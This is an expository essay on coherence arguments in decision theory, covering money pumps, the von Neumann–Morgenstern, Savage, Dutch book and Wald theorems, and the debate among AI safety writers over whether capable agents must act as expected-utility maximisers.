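# Coherence arguments as a measure of agent efficiency, and where they fail for real agents

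## What coherence means and why it is linked to efficiency

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An agent is coherent when its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences and, where outcomes are uncertain, a single set of probabilities. Coherence doesn't limit what the agent wants, so a miser and a saint can both be coherent. According to coherence arguments, an incoherent agent is inefficient because it will, in some circumstances, give up something it values and get nothing in return. Philosophers have used such arguments to say how people ought to reason, and economists built their standard theory of choice on closely related mathematics. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have also used coherence arguments to predict how very capable machines would behave.

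### Preferences, utilities and dominated strategies

An agent prefers onion pizza to mushroom pizza if it ranks onion higher, and the usual evidence for a preference is a choice. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines preference by choice alone, so an agent prefers onion if it takes the onion slice when offered both. An agent that considers the two slices equally good is indifferent between them.

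Most real options have uncertain results. Decision theorists call an option a lottery if it has several possible outcomes, each with some probability, so driving to work by the motorway, with a one-in-ten chance of a jam, is a lottery. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and the agent is offered a coin flip that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the flip is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore trade an apple for the flip.

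An agent's utilities only represent how it trades one thing off against another. Doubling them all, or adding a million to each, changes none of its choices.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "give up an apple for an orange, but never for a plum". A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing to trade an apple for a coin flip that wins either an orange or three plums is dominated, because both prizes are worth more than the apple. Suppose instead that tails wins nothing and the coin is weighted to land heads 60% of the time. The flip's expected utility is 1.2, so a maximiser still gives up the apple, but refusing is no longer dominated, because an agent that refuses does better if the coin lands tails. For a single choice, then, maximising expected utility is a much stricter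 requirement than avoiding dominated strategies. Coherence arguments are meant to close that gap by considering many choices together.

### A penny for the same slice

The best-known example of such a pattern is a circular preference. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher utility than mushroom, and mushroom a higher utility than onion.

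The diner's tastes are a practical problem as well as a mathematical one, because they can lose the diner money. Suppose the diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, somebody offers a free swap from pineapple to onion, then another from onion to mushroom, and the diner accepts both. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Keeping the slice and the penny would have been better in one respect and worse in none, so the diner has followed a dominated strategy. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with less than it began with.

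Yudkowsky says the penny can stand for the time and effort of moving slices around, which nobody gets back. This is his answer to the objection that the penny is not lost because another person has it.

The argument rules out only circular preferences and gives no reason to like onion. A diner could rank the three toppings in any of the six possible orders without ties and be safe from this series of trades.

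### Alice's fruit

Circular preferences are easy to spot when a person states them, but harder to spot in a record of trades between different goods. In Yudkowsky's second example, Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Alice gives | Alice gets | Alice then holds | Value of an orange that would justify the trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 apples | 2 oranges | 0 apples, 3 oranges | at least 4 apples |
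| 2 | 1 orange | 2 apples | 2 apples, 2 oranges | at most 2 apples |
| 3 | 1 orange | 3 apples | 5 apples, 1 orange | at most 3 apples |

She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. She lost the apples because no single value of an orange justifies both trades, as the last column shows. If p is the value of an orange in apples, the first trade makes sense only if p is at least 4, and the second only if p is at most 2.

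If Alice had stuck to any one price, she would have handled the same three offers sensibly. At a price above 4, she would have made the first trade and stopped with 3 oranges. At a price between 3 and 4, she would have refused all three offers. At a price below 3, and knowing what was coming, she would have waited for the third offer and finished with 11 apples. None of these results dominates another. Which one is best depends on how much Alice likes oranges, which the argument doesn't determine.

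Her trades are inconsistent even if the price of an orange can vary, as it might if an orange matters more to someone who has only one. If she saw each trade as an improvement, she prefers 3 oranges to her original basket, 2 apples and 2 oranges to the 3 oranges, and 5 apples and 1 orange to the 2 apples and 2 oranges. She also prefers her original basket to the final one because it holds more apples, so her preferences form a circle, as they did with the pizza toppings.

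A fruit dealer could leave exactly the same record through bad luck, with nothing wrong in her preferences, if she bought oranges at four apples each because she expected the price to rise and sold them when it fell. The example shows a fault in Alice's preferences only if each trade reflects how much she values the fruit itself, and we can't tell that from a record of trades alone.

### A hospital budget

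The same reasoning applies when people resist putting a price on something. Yudkowsky uses an example from a 2000 psychology experiment about a hospital administrator named Robert, who must decide whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

Suppose Robert has a budget of $100,000,000 and, for now, cares only about the number of lives he saves. His options include the transplant, which saves one life for $1,000,000; a dialysis machine, which saves three for $100,000; and hygiene training for nurses, which costs $10,000 and is expected to save a hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he has saved one person with money that would have saved thirty. He can avoid mistakes of this kind only if there is some cut-off, say $500,000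 a life, such that he accepts the options that cost less per life and rejects those that cost more. An observer could then describe him as pricing a life at $500,000, although he may never have thought of a figure and money matters to him only because he could spend it on saving other lives.

If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Very large options are an exception to this pattern. He has to reject a programme that saves 100,000 people for $200,000,000 because he cannot afford it, even though it costs only $2,000 a life.

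Efficiency also requires Robert to use a consistent exchange rate between different kinds of patient, but again it leaves the choice of rate to him. If he values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, it makes sense for him to move $100,000 from a scheme that saves eight seventy-year-olds to one that saves two ten-year-olds, even though this saves six fewer people. But if he elsewhere gives up two ten-year-olds to save four seventy-year-olds, the two decisions together save no extra ten-year-olds and lose four seventy-year-olds. This is the same mistake Alice made, and anyone who cares about old people at all can object to it, whatever weight they give to children.

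### From betting to artificial intelligence

The link between consistency and sure loss was first a claim about belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti reached it independently in the 1920s, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*, a chapter on the view that a probability is one person's degree of belief. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after his death. De Finetti had a full account by April 1928 and published first, in 1930.

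Both men measured belief by betting. In the version Gillies gives, Mr B names a number q for some event, and Ms A then chooses a stake S. He pays her q × S, and she pays him S if the event happens. She may choose a negative stake, which puts him on the other side of the bet, so he has no reason to name a number above or below his real opinion. Suppose he names 0.6 for a coin landing heads and 0.7 for the same coin landing tails, and she sets both stakes at $1. He pays $1.30 and collects $1 whichever way the coin falls, so he is certain to lose 30 cents. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Mr B's numbers are coherent if Ms A cannot find stakes that make him lose whatever happens, and this is the case exactly when they obey the standard rules of probability. He would have been safe naming 0.6 and 0.4, or even 0.1 and 0.9.

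Ramsey used the word "consistency" and mentioned Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, only in passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti in 1937 called beliefs incoherent if they were open to a Dutch book and coherent otherwise.

Bets of this kind test beliefs but not preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed preferences with a list of axioms from which expected utility follows, and Leonard Savage and others extended the theory to cases without known probabilities. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro questioned why a machine that arose in some complicated way should obey these axioms. In his talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that it would be more persuasive to show that a system that breaks them wastes resources. He called such a weakness a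 vulnerability, something that "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". His example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who wastes time and fuel driving in a loop even without a bookmaker to exploit these preferences.

Omohundro concluded in a 2007 paper that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design that von Neumann's economics describes. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. A decade later, Yudkowsky's essay brought the case to a wider audience, using pizza and fruit as examples.

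### The argument in three steps

Without the examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that is not coherent is liable to waste something it values.
2. A sufficiently capable agent does not waste what it values.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent is coherent, and an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility.

The first step needs a proof, which the stories about pizza and fruit do not provide. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that they are closer to intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He points to real theorems, but philosophers dispute whether any of them fully proves the step.

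A second weakness is that an agent "liable" to waste may never suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, may decline to bet, or may even end up on the winning side of the same bets. Similarly, the diner with circular tastes loses nothing in a restaurant that serves only mushroom. The argument gets from its first step to its third only if capable agents avoid even the waste that they could suffer but so far have not.

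Omohundro tried to fill this gap. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed the flaw because the bird's ancestors never met a shiny bumper. He argued that a machine able to examine and rewrite itself would look for such flaws in advance and remove them. That is a reasonable guess about such a machine, but the argument is much weaker for an agent that cannot inspect its own preferences, or that learns only from the situations it meets.

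Perfect coherence also usually requires too much computation, as Yudkowsky grants. He argues instead that a very capable machine would look coherent to us, because if it still went in circles, it would do so in ways too subtle for people to notice. This is a weaker claim than the third step, since it concerns only what people can detect and allows the machine to be wasteful in ways they can't.

All these examples involve a single agent, but many of the agents that people most want to predict, such as firms, governments, families and teams of programs, are made of parts. Suppose three friends share a pizza and their money, and decide everything by majority vote. From best to worst, the first ranks the toppings onion, pineapple, mushroom; the second pineapple, mushroom, onion; and the third mushroom, onion, pineapple. Each friend's preferences are coherent, but the group prefers onion to pineapple,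 pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, each by two votes to one. It will therefore vote to pay a penny for each swap until it is back to the slice it started with. Does the pressure to avoid waste push such a group towards one shared set of preferences, as it is supposed to push a single agent, or can the group stop wasting pennies while its members still want different things?

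## What the coherence theorems assume and prove

Writers on coherence usually cite four theorems about a single agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are about preferences, the Dutch book theorem is about degrees of belief, and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about policies. The mathematics is not in doubt, but people disagree about whether any of the four shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or waste something. The two theorems about preferences do not involve waste.

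### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries with known probabilities. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, provided the remaining chance brings the same thing in both cases.
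- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers, and equal expected utilities when the agent is indifferent between them.

A person who wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of death for a dollar violates continuity. Completeness is easier to violate than it looks. Suppose someone can't choose between a medical career in Oslo and a musical one in Lisbon, and still can't choose when the Oslo salary goes up by one pound. If she were indifferent, the extra pound would make her choose Oslo, so she must have a gap in her preferences. No utility function can represent that gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

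Showing that breaking an axiom leads to waste requires a separate argument for each axiom. The pizza story is one for transitivity. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another for independence, adapted from an experiment called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less.

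Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how these preferences can lose money. The switch starts at A, and the player can pay a penny to move it before or after a coin toss. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch there. If the coin lands tails, the $1 million at A becomes certain, and she pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her one penny on heads and two on tails.

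But she loses the pennies only if she fails to look ahead. A player who foresees that she will move the switch back can keep her first penny. The argument therefore needs an assumption about how she plans, which is not part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In a comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Said Achmiz objected that the essay defends transitivity and independence but leaves out completeness and continuity, the two axioms he finds most suspect.

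### Savage's theorem, and a gap in it

Savage did not assume known probabilities. His agent ranks acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't. Savage assumed seven postulates about the ranking, the first of which includes completeness, and derived from them a utility function and a probability for every event. The probabilities come from choices between bets with the same prize. An agent that would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads must consider rain more likely than heads.

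Savage had something like waste in mind. Under his "sure-thing principle", if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that an event had happened or that it hadn't, you should prefer it now. But Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he used this only as an informal motivation for two of his postulates and then largely dropped it.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, found that an agent can obey all of Savage's postulates and still be willing to swap an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. The postulates require probabilities to add up only for finitely many events at a time, so they allow a draw from all the positive whole numbers in which each number has probability zero, although one of them is bound to come up. Suppose a ticket pays 1/n pounds if the number n comes up, and that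 utility is measured in pounds. The first thousand numbers together have probability zero, and every later number pays less than a thousandth of a pound, so the ticket's expected utility is below a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any larger number, so the expected utility is zero, and the agent is willing to give the ticket away for nothing even though it always pays something.

In April 2026 Shuo Li announced a more general result, proved with a colleague, that every agent satisfying Savage's axioms has the flaw, given the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption from set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists ways to rule out the flaw, such as requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of events or adding dominance as an axiom.

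I don't expect anyone to lose money this way, because Wakker also showed that the problem disappears for acts with finitely many outcomes. But it still matters to the logic of the dispute, because it shows that obeying Savage's axioms and avoiding dominated choices are different properties, so Savage's theorem can't be a restated theorem about waste.

### The Dutch book theorem

In the Dutch book theorem, the waste is a sure loss. An agent that will take either side of a bet at the price it names is open to such a loss exactly when its prices break the rules of probability. For tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, those rules are that no price is negative, a ticket on an event that is sure to happen costs $1, and when two events can't both happen, the price of a ticket on "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices.

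Mr B lost 30 cents because his probabilities of 60% for heads and 70% for tails added up to more than 100%. An agent also loses out when its probabilities add up to less than 100%, as Yudkowsky shows with apples. If an agent's probabilities for all possible outcomes add up to 90%, it values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99 apples, so it refuses to trade one apple for them.

The same method gives the rule for conditional probability. Suppose an agent pays $0.60 for a ticket on rain, $0.20 for a ticket on both rain and a late train, and $0.70 for a ticket on a late train that is refunded if it doesn't rain. The combined ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A bookmaker sells the agent ten rain tickets and ten refundable tickets, and buys ten combined tickets from it.

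| What happens | Rain tickets | Refundable tickets | Combined tickets | Agent's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rain | −$6 | $0 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Rain, train on time | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Rain, train late | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

Real bookmakers don't buy and sell at a single price, because better-informed customers would take whichever side was profitable. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and treats the bets as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent merely prefers more apples to fewer. The theorem also constrains only beliefs, which is a more serious limit on the coherence argument. The diner with circular tastes in pizza could price every event in a way that satisfies the theorem and still pay a penny to end up with the slice they started with.

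### Wald's theorem in two states

Yudkowsky says the real argument for expected utility is Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. But simple numbers are enough to demonstrate the case with only two states of the world.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two states it is in and can choose among three policies, whose utilities in the two states are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two policies beats (4, 4) in both states. But the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between them, which gives an average of 5 in each state, so the coin toss dominates (4, 4). The policy (4, 4) is also never the best choice, whatever the agent believes about the states. If the first state has probability p, the other two policies have expected utilities of 10p and 10(1 − p), and the larger of these is always at least 5.

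Now replace (4, 4) with (6, 6). The coin toss no longer beats it, and for some beliefs it is the best policy available.

| Probability of the first state | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (6, 6) | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | (0, 10) |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | tie |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | (10, 0) |

The theorem generalises this pattern. With finitely many states and policies, and an agent that may mix policies at random, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. These probabilities follow from the theorem, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume them.

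In Wald's statistical setting, a policy fixes an action for each observation the agent might make. Its expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, so the best policy chooses the best action for each observation separately. An agent that updated its starting probabilities by Bayes' rule would choose the same actions. An undominated policy therefore looks like the policy of an agent that begins with some beliefs and learns from evidence.

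### Why it works

A graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with its utility in the first state on the horizontal axis and its utility in the second on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a solid shape without dents. When (6, 6) is available, the upper-right edge of the shape runs from (0, 10) to (6, 6) and then to (10, 0).

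Any improvement on (6, 6) would have to lie above it, to its right, or both, and no attainable point does. If two shapes have no dents and don't overlap, a straight line can separate them. So a line through (6, 6) has every attainable point on it or on one side, and every improvement on it or on the other. We can write the line as ax + by = c, with improvements where ax + by ≥ c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because then a large enough gain in one state would carry an improvement to the wrong side. Dividing both by their sum turns them into probabilities. With those probabilities, all points on the line have the same expected utility and no attainable point lies beyond it, so (6, 6) maximizes expected utility.

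The line's slope gives the probabilities. From (0, 10) to (6, 6) the edge drops 4 for every 6 across, giving a probability of 0.4 for the first state. From (6, 6) to (10, 0) it drops 6 for every 4 across, giving 0.6. The line through (6, 6) can have any slope between those two, so every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 works. The point (4, 4) lies below the edge from (0, 10) to (10, 0), so any downward-sloping line through it has attainable points above it.

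A flat surface replaces the line when there are more states. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) applies the same steps to infinitely many states, under conditions that keep the shape closed and the payoffs continuous. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) goes further by using infinitely small numbers.

With infinitely many options, an undominated choice may maximize expected utility only if some state has probability zero. Suppose the attainable pairs of utilities in two states fill a quarter of a disc of radius 1. The point (1, 0) is undominated because every other point gives less utility in the first state. But if the second state has any positive probability, a point slightly further round the curve has higher expected utility, so only an agent certain of the first state would choose (1, 0). *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*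 (2021) restores the requirement that every probability be above zero by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the second state has such a probability, moving from (1, 0) to any other ordinary point on the curve lowers the first state's contribution to expected utility by more than an infinitesimal amount and raises the second state's by only an infinitesimal amount.

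### What goes into the theorem

Wald's theorem takes utilities as given, and the numbers in the example are utilities. Suppose they were pounds instead, and the agent's utility were the square root of the money. The policy (4, 4) would then be worth (2, 2), while the coin toss would average about 1.58 in each state. This change in how much the agent values extra money makes (4, 4), which looked wasteful before, undominated. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) finds that changes in payoffs reliably enlarge the set of undominated options only if they act on the payoffs in each state separately, as taking square roots does.

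We counted a coin toss between 10 and 0 as worth 5, which also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds. So Wald's theorem starts from expected utility for known odds and extends it to unknown states of the world.

The theorem also doesn't take the agent's actual beliefs into account. An agent that is 99% sure of the first state and still picks (0, 10) expects 0.1 when it could expect 9.9. This is a terrible choice given its beliefs, but it is undominated because no other option does as well in the second state. If the list of possible states is long enough, almost any behaviour is undominated. A man who spends his life savings digging up his lawn has an undominated policy as long as the list includes a state in which an enormous treasure is buried there.

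### Thornley's charge

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, by which he meant theorems showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The coherence argument starts from the claim that such agents are liable to do this. Thornley examined the results that writers on AI had cited for that claim and found that none of them proves it.

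| Theorem | What goes in | What comes out | Where waste appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Known probabilities and four axioms, including completeness | Utilities | Nowhere |
| Savage | Seven postulates, including completeness | Utilities and probabilities | Nowhere |
| Dutch book | Prices for bets | Prices that obey the rules of probability | Sure loss |
| Complete class | Utilities in every state, and so complete preferences | Probabilities | Dominated policies |

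Two other theorems on his list have the same problem. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also derives expected utility from axioms about preference, and Cox's theorem is about when degrees of belief behave like probabilities.

Thornley accepts that money pumps exist but says that a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on contestable assumptions about how the agent will behave. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book that gives money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If the case for completeness fails, so do those three arguments. Thornley thinks it does fail, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pumps by following a suitable plan.

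He finds the same flaw in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. The traveller driving in a loop shows that circular preferences waste resources. But suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has a gap between A and C. Its preferences are not transitive, but they contain no circle for anyone to exploit. Omohundro's step from "no circles" to transitivity requires the agent to compare every pair of options, which he never argued for.

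### The replies

In a review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not the main coherence theorem, and arguably isn't one at all, because it assumes the probabilities. In his view, most critics know only that theorem and attack its axioms, but the results that matter are Wald's and Savage's, which derive the probabilities. He said these show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some set of probabilities or wastes resources.

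That description is fair to Wald's theorem, once utilities are given, but not to Savage's. Savage's theorem doesn't mention resources, and Wakker showed that it permits an agent to throw some away. Wentworth himself thought that the known theorems had serious problems and that the real coherence theorem was still undiscovered.

Other critics rejected Thornley's definition. Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way, and many results fit that usage. One commenter compared Thornley's title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the famous ones don't cover every voting system. Thornley answered that people may use the words as they like, but that the coherence argument still needs a particular theorem. The argument doesn't follow from the theorems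 that fit the loose definition.

Another commenter proved a small theorem to show that money-pump claims can have proofs. The theorem assumes that an agent has a price for switching from any situation to any other, and that it never loses money on a round trip. If the agent would pay 2 pence to go from the first situation to the second, and 3 pence to go from the second to the third, then it must demand at least 5 pence to return to the first, or it would lose money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The commenter had already noted that the set-up implicitly assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

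One critic posed a sharper challenge, asking for a description of a powerful agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser and doesn't choose dominated strategies. The critic said that a rock also escapes Wald's theorem, because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be treated as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His example was an arbitrarily capable agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but has a preferential gap between each of these and another option, B. This answers the logical challenge, but doesn't show whether anyone would build such an agent or whether it would keep its gaps for long.

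### What survives

Thornley is right that none of the theorems derives a utility function from only the assumption that an agent avoids waste, and by the end of the exchange his critics mostly agreed with him about what the theorems prove. The critics are right that the theorems still prove something substantial. If an agent already has utilities for outcomes and values gambles with known odds by their expected utility, then avoiding dominated policies forces it to act as if it had probabilities as well.

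This constraint becomes much tighter when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a cautious agent always picks the policy with the best worst case. Offered (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), it picks (6, 6), which maximizes expected utility if the first state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Offered (10, 0) and (2, 2) in a second problem that depends on the same unknown state, it picks (2, 2), which maximizes expected utility only if that probability is at most 0.2. Neither choice is dominated on its own. But if utilities from the two problems add up, the agent gets a total of 8 in either state, when it could have had 10 in either state by picking (0, 10) and then (10, 0). This is the same mistake Alice made with the fruit, with states of the world in place of apples and oranges.

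The agent can avoid the loss without giving up its caution if it knows both problems in advance and treats them as one. The combined policy with the best worst case yields 10 in each state, and an expected-utility maximiser that gives the first state a probability of 0.3 would also choose it. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) makes the general point that someone who treats decisions in Wald's way may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and yet always choose as an expected-utility maximiser would, even if her rule is to guard against the worst case. An observer who learns that an agent never wastes anything can therefore predict the form of its choices, but can't infer that it reasons with probabilities.

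Other work also starts with utilities and derives probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) take a person's utilities as known and ask when some set of beliefs could justify the values she places on uncertain options. For a single set of probabilities, they use a theorem from finance that links the absence of risk-free profits to prices that some set of probabilities could explain. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes dominance as the basic requirement instead of trying to construct utilities from preferences.

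Completeness remains unproved. Borie (2023), in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, shows that without it, Savage's approach yields several sets of probabilities and several utility functions instead of one of each. The agent prefers one act to another when all of them agree, and leaves the two acts unranked when they don't. Its preferences still have a lot of structure, but it does not maximise a single expected utility like the agent in the third step of the coherence argument.

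Whether an agent has wasted anything depends on what we assume it cares about. In Thornley's example, an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that with no restriction on what an agent may value, any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. Wentworth answered that coherence theorems have content once we identify resources that the agent would rather keep than lose, such as money or energy. One way to restrict what the agent may value is to assume that it cares only about the state it ends up in.

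## Coherence as efficient pursuit of a distant outcome

Shah had made his point about histories in 2018, as an objection to the whole coherence argument. For any policy, one can invent a utility function that awards one point each time the agent does what the policy prescribes and nothing otherwise. The policy earns the highest possible score, so an agent that follows it maximises expected utility. By this standard, a robot that twitches according to a table of random numbers is an expected utility maximiser, and so is the diner who pays a penny to get back the slice they started with. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that this diner doesn't care about pizza and pays the penny because they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen and back.

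A function that gives every outcome the same utility also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no real predictions.

Shah expected people to build machines with goals, but he objected that the coherence theorems give no reason to expect this. If the coherence argument shows only that some utility function over histories fits the agent, then its conclusion applies to both a highly intelligent machine and a brick, and nobody can use it to predict what either will do.

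### What counts as the same outcome

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, looks for a non-trivial version of the claim in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's utility depends on whole histories, the trip shows only a preference for travelling in a circle. If it depends on the state of the world at each moment, and the traveller could have stayed at home, the trip wastes $150.

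The argument needs utilities over states, but Ngo found no theorem that requires an agent to have them. Such utilities also exclude some sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, but the world at the end of that time may contain no trace of whether anyone did. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while wrongly believing that he had played the rest.

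A further difficulty is that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since he is older and remembers the trip. If those differences count, he never faces the same choice twice, and no record of his choices can be inconsistent. People normally ignore such details. When someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the person now remembers refusing the first offer. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's overall argument.

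Philosophers and economists had met the same problem without considering machines. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives or values. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses the philosopher John Broome's worry that transitivity forbids nothing if its defenders can always answer a counterexample by describing the outcomes in finer detail. Decision theory can't settle how detailed the description should be. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), the standard theory assumes that the description already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge the description.

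### A cache with a wrong number

Wentworth responds by specifying what the utility depends on before looking at the agent's behaviour. In his earlier exchange with Shah, he proposed resources such as money and energy. By 2024, he preferred something far from the agent's present choice, typically the state of the world at some later date.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, introduces the idea with a cache, which is a program's store of answers it has already worked out. His program computes the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a fault changes one entry, and three neighbouring entries now read 3, 5, 11. Since 3 + 5 is 8, these three entries are enough to reveal an error. He calls a cache coherent if every such local check succeeds. The rule and the first two entries determine the rest,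 so a cache that starts with 1, 3 and continues 4, 7, 11 is also coherent, though it doesn't hold the Fibonacci numbers.

The same idea applies to planning. In Wentworth's game, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can:

- double the number if it is a multiple of 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

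A move that would take the number out of range leaves it unchanged, and the score depends only on the final number. Suppose the score equals that number. With one turn left, 97 is worth 99, because the player can add 2. With more turns left, the player can find a number's value by working backwards from the last turn. For example, the four moves lead from 23 to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 after five turns is the largest of the values those four numbers have after six.

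Write V(S, t) for the best final score the player can still reach from state S at time t. Then

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over all the states S′ that the player can reach in one step. At the final time, the value of a state is just its utility. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

The player's goal directly determines only the values at the final time. If the best final number were 12 instead of 99, most of the values would change, but the value of 23 would still have to equal the largest of the same four entries, because the rules of the game determine which numbers the player can reach from 23. An observer who can read the player's table of values can therefore check it for coherence without knowing the goal.

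People also have stored values, such as a good opinion of broccoli picked up from someone who called it healthy. Wentworth thinks these values can easily go wrong. Someone who hears often enough that spreading a certain message is important may come to value spreading it, whether or not that serves anything else they want.

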